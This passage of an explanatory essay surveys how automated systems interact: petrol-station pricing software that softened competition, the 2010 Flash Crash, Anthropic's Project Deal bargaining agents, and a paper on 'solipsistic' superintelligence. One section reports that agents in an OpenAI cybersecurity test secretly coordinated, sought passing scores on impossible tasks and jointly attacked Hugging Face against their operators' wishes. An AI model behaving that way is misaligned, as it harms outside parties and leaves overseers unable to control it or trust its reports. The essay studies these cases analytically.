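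Respect for boundaries could still leave humans with only a small part of the future. In the last version of Carlsmith's story, the paperclip-lovers are cleverer and harder-working than everyone else. They never break the law, and all their neighbours get richer because of them. They eventually own nearly everything and turn distant galaxies into paperclips, while other people live safely on their own land. Carlsmith thinks this would be a catastrophic waste, though a very different kind of wrong from murder or theft. To prevent it, agents who value love, joy and beauty would need enough power to keep those things in the world.

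## How AI systems in use have behaved towards one another

Automated systems already set prices in competition with one another, trade shares and haggle over second-hand goods. None is close to a superintelligence, but they face opponents that nobody chose for an experiment, and their mistakes can cost real money.

### Petrol stations that stopped undercutting each other

Pricing software became widely available to German petrol stations in 2017. It learns from past sales and rivals' prices, and its developers say that most customers let it set prices without human approval. Since 2013, stations have had to report every price change to a public database, so the software can track rivals' prices constantly. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) used the same data to measure the software's effect on margins, the gap between retail and wholesale prices.

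The researchers didn't know which stations had bought the software, so they looked for sudden changes in how each station set its prices. They tracked how many times a day a station changed its prices, how quickly it reacted to rivals, and how it responded to oil prices and to local weather, according to a summary by two of them (Clark and Ershov, 2023). They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these four measures had their sharpest change within the same four weeks. About 20 per cent of stations met this test, mostly in the summer of 2017, when the software was coming onto the market.

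Stations with good managers might have adopted early and raised their margins anyway. To account for this, the economists predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's stations that had adopted, since head office's decisions shouldn't depend on a single manager. They estimated that adoption raised margins by about 15 per cent on average.

The effect depended on who else had adopted. These results come from an earlier draft, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021).

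| Local market | Change in margin |
|---|---|
| One station, which adopts | No significant change |
| Two stations, one adopts | No change |
| Two stations, both adopt | Up about 38 per cent |

The last figure ranges from 30 to almost 40 per cent across versions of the study. The pattern suggests that the software weakened competition, because better demand forecasting alone should also have helped stations without competitors. Margins began to rise only about a year after both stations adopted the software. By then, each station had become more likely to match the other's price cuts immediately, but no more likely to match its price increases.

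Fast matching makes undercutting unprofitable. Suppose two stations each sell 1,000 litres a day at a margin of 9 cents, earning €90. One cuts its price by a cent for a day and attracts half of the other's customers until the other responds. It earns €120 a day at first, from 1,500 litres at 8 cents, and €80 a day once its rival has matched the cut. If that takes *h* hours, it earns

80 + 5*h*/3

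euros over the day, which is more than 90 only if *h* is above 6. A manager who checks the competition twice a day leaves time for a profitable cut, but a program that checks every few minutes does not.

This is the same incentive that keeps two patient farmers honest, except that here drivers pay for the cooperation. The stations can cooperate without moral motives or secret meetings. The study could not observe which program each station ran, so the systems may not have been independent. Harrington (2024) notes that many German stations used software from one supplier, a2i Systems. Two copies of the same program might behave more like one seller with two stations than like rivals.

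Lawmakers can change the rules of competition, though not always to customers' advantage. Since April 2026, Germany has let fuel stations raise prices only once a day, at noon, under a rule introduced during an energy crisis. *Predictable Prices, Higher Margins* (2026) finds that margins on petrol rose by 5 to 6 cents a litre, with no significant change for diesel. A station that cuts its price now can't raise it again until noon, which may have made stations less willing to cut prices.

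### A crash that no program aimed for

Automated systems can also harm one another without competing for anything in particular. On 6 May 2010, in what became known as the Flash Crash, the Dow Jones index of American shares fell by nearly 1,000 points, briefly erasing about $1 trillion in market value. A trader had used a program to sell 75,000 contracts whose value follows a share index. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, the program offered contracts at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

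High volume usually means that there are plenty of buyers, but volume also rises when traders resell the same contracts to each other. The program sells 9% of the previous minute's volume. If traders resell each contract five times within a minute, the program's sale of one contract adds six trades to the volume, and the program sells another 0.54 contracts in the next minute. If they resell it eleven times, the program sells another 1.08, so each sale leads to a larger one. CNNMoney (2010) reported that high-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell very quickly, and other buyers absorbed the first sales. The selling program then responded to the higher volume by selling more.

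Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues found that the most active high-frequency traders did not change their trading pattern as prices fell in the 2010 Flash Crash. The crash could therefore have happened even if no program had malfunctioned or been designed to make prices collapse. The seller had every reason to want a good price. A slightly more intelligent program would have checked the price before selling more, so the crash is poor evidence that a superintelligence could not avoid such failures. It is better evidence that a rule can work in an ordinary market and fail when other programs react to it.

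### Agents that haggle for their owners

Language models can now bargain for people in ordinary conversation. In December 2025, Anthropic gave 69 employees each an AI agent and a $100 budget. The agents asked the employees what they wanted to buy and sell, then negotiated for a week without consulting them again. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) reports that the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, including the purchase of a snowboard identical to one the buyer already owned.

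Anthropic ran four versions of the market at once. In two, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each person's agent had an even chance of using the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. The same broken bicycle, with the same buyer and seller, sold for $65 when the seller's agent used Opus and $38 when it used Haiku.

Across items that sold more than once, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. The same item would therefore sell for about $5.13 more if Opus sold it to Haiku than if Haiku sold it to Opus. That difference is a quarter of the average price of $20.05. Opus users also completed about two more deals each than Haiku users. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no clear difference.

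People exchanged goods only for deals made in one of the all-Opus markets, so they never carried out the deals that revealed the difference between the models. Opus may also have been better at finding good buyers and sellers, which would make it look more skilled at haggling than it was. Still, simulations have produced similar results. Anthropic says its own resemble those of *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), in which agents bargained over the prices of real products. In *E-Commerce Bench* (2026), models kept between 60 and 81 per cent of the bargaining range when buying from simulated suppliers, but none pushed prices down to the suppliers' costs.

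Greater skill got these agents better terms, but they still needed the other side to agree. An Opus agent could not simply take the bicycle, and the bicycle owner's agent could always refuse to sell, which limited how much the weaker side could lose.

People seldom refuse a bad deal if they think it is a good one. Participants rated deals made by Opus 4.05 on average and deals made by Haiku 4.06, on a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 11 preferred what Haiku had got them. Reciprocity and reputation can't restrain a strong bargainer if the people who lose out to it don't know that they have done badly.

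### Copies with a common purpose

In those markets, every gain in price for one side was a loss for the other. Agents that share a goal have much less to bargain over. In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on a cybersecurity test, intending each to work alone. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the independent evaluator METR, found that about 1,200 of them communicated anyway, and that about 700 joined a joint attack on the AI platform Hugging Face.

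The agents ran on several OpenAI models, so they were closely related but not identical. Many had impossible tasks but still sought a passing score. They had little reason to fight, since one agent's success did not prevent another's, and much to gain from sharing information, since what one learned could help all the others.

Some agents went further and risked failing their own tasks to learn something useful to the group. A selfish player in a public goods game would leave that to someone else. However, some of the agents believed they had already spoiled their own chances, so they had little to lose. Their behaviour could have come from an inherited disposition to help or from a calculation about a shared goal, and the incident does not show which.

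The agents also developed rules about who was responsible for a piece of work and when others should stop. Their goals hardly conflicted, but they still needed norms because hundreds of helpers can easily get in one another's way. This supports the view that norms do more than restrain cheats.

The incident is much weaker evidence of how rivals would behave, since agents competing for a single prize would have had reason to hide what they knew or mislead the others. But these agents cooperated very effectively against the wishes of the people they worked for, so developers can't assume that similar agents will stay separate or report one another.

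### An advantage that undermines itself

Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) argue in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* that events like the Flash Crash reveal a flaw in how developers build AI. Most training and testing treats the world as if it does not respond to what the system does. A system built this way learns patterns in other agents' past behaviour, but once it exploits those patterns, the other agents change what they do, which erodes its advantage. Trivedi and colleagues call such a system "solipsistic", after the philosophical idea that only one's own mind exists.

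The paper's formal argument starts with the standard model of a single decision-maker, in which *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) is the probability that the world moves from state *s* to state *s*′ after action *a*. This probability does not depend on the system's policy π, its rule for choosing actions. When others adapt to the policy, the probability comes to depend on it, written *P*<sub>π</sub>, and the rewards may change too. The paper calls this "endogenous non-stationarity", a change in the world that the system itself brings about.

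Let *J*<sub>train</sub> be how well a policy does on historical data, and *J*<sub>deploy</sub> how well it does once others have responded. The "train-test-deploy gap" is

*J*<sub>train</sub>(π) − *J*<sub>deploy</sub>(π).

A policy is "self-undermining" if the adjustment that most improves the first score makes the second one worse. In symbols,

∇*J*<sub>train</sub> · ∇*J*<sub>deploy</sub> < 0,

where each ∇ is the direction in which that score rises fastest.

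For example, an AI that buys fish for a chain of restaurants might notice that sellers cut their prices late on Fridays. Let *x* be the share of its order that it delays until then. On past data, it would save 1,000*x* euros a week, so it should delay everything. But suppose the sellers notice the late orders and shrink the discount in proportion, to a fraction 1 − *x* of what it was. The real saving is

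1,000*x*(1 − *x*).

The AI saves the most, €250, when it delays half its order. If it delays the whole order, it saves nothing, although the historical data predicted a saving of €1,000. Beyond one half, each further delay raises the saving predicted from past data but lowers the actual saving.

Trivedi and colleagues prove that this must happen if the other agents make their best response to the policy, their responses change smoothly as the policy changes, and those responses are strong and harmful enough. Changing the policy would then bring a gain if the other agents did not respond, but the harm from their responses is larger. In the fish market, delaying a little more brings a direct gain of 1,000(1 − *x*) and an indirect loss of 1,000*x*, so the loss is larger once *x* exceeds one half.

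### A system that predicts the response

An AI that understood the fish sellers would delay half its order. This would maximise its actual savings, so it would no longer be undermining itself. But it would save €250 a week instead of €1,000, because good prediction corrects the mistake without removing the strategic constraint.

Trivedi and colleagues describe a solipsistic superintelligence, at its limit, as able to anticipate everything except the response to its own deployment. A superintelligence in the usual sense, which includes being far better than people at strategy, would not have that blind spot. Their argument therefore applies to such a system only if the response is impossible to predict, and they give several reasons to think it might be.

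A prediction can change what it predicts. An election forecast, for example, can affect who turns out to vote. This makes forecasting harder, but not impossible. Suppose a candidate will get 60 per cent of the vote, minus half a point for every point by which the published forecast exceeds 50. A forecast of 60 will be wrong, because the candidate will then get 55, but a forecast of 56.7 will be right, because it accounts for its own effect on the vote.

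They also argue that each side must model how the other side models it, and so on without end. Finding a Nash equilibrium often stops this regress, but if there are several, a player may not be able to work out by reasoning which one the others expect. Rivals can also make themselves unpredictable on purpose. If a defender tosses a fair coin to decide which of two gates to guard, a superintelligence that can't see the coin will guess right only half the time.

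Deploying a powerful AI might create situations with no precedent, and the possible responses can combine in an enormous number of ways. Trivedi and colleagues point to financial markets, where decades of better models have not produced reliable long-range forecasts. But traders compete against others with similar tools, so predictable profits disappear quickly. The market record is therefore weaker evidence about a system that predicts far better than everyone else. Such a system might also need to predict only a few important responses, or it might choose a plan that works against most possible responses.

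Their other objection would apply even if prediction were perfect. People in open societies expect to be able to challenge important decisions, and they may resist a system that decides for them. Such resistance constrains an AI that cares about their consent or needs their cooperation. An AI that could ignore the resistance would have only a moral reason to respect it.

### Rivals that cannot respond in time

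The proof also depends on other agents responding. If the fish sellers never noticed the late orders, the indirect cost would be zero and the AI would save €1,000 every week. Trivedi and colleagues note that AI developers can make changes in days that take organisations months, and that laws and customs change even more slowly. They treat this difference in speed as a danger, but it also weakens their claim that exploitation is self-defeating.

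Suppose the sellers do respond, but only after *T* weeks, and the AI must choose one policy for a year. Delaying everything saves 1,000*T* euros, all of it before they respond. Delaying half saves €500 a week at first and €250 a week afterwards, for a total of

500*T* + 250(52 − *T*) = 13,000 + 250*T*.

Greed does better if *T* is above about 17. If the early gains could buy the whole market, a much shorter delay might be enough, because the sellers would have no later chance to respond.

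The responses a system provokes do not always harm it. On average, a German petrol station gained nothing by adopting pricing software when its rival had not. When the rival adopted it too, both stations gained and drivers lost. In Project Deal, people with weaker agents did not notice that they were losing out, so they had no reason to change. An advantage provokes responses that weaken it only if the people or systems it harms can notice the harm, have a better option and can take it in time.

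Trivedi and colleagues recommend testing AI systems against opponents that adapt, since a fixed test cannot show how others will respond. Such testing could help developers catch the fish buyer's mistake. It might also train a system to exploit others more skilfully, by teaching it which responses to expect and how soon.

But their title makes a different claim from their proof, namely that a solipsistic superintelligence is unlikely to be cooperative. They use "cooperation" to mean the process through which a society settles on good arrangements and avoids bad ones. A system with no rival able to respond could go on exploiting others without undermining itself, so it would have even less strategic reason to take part in that process.
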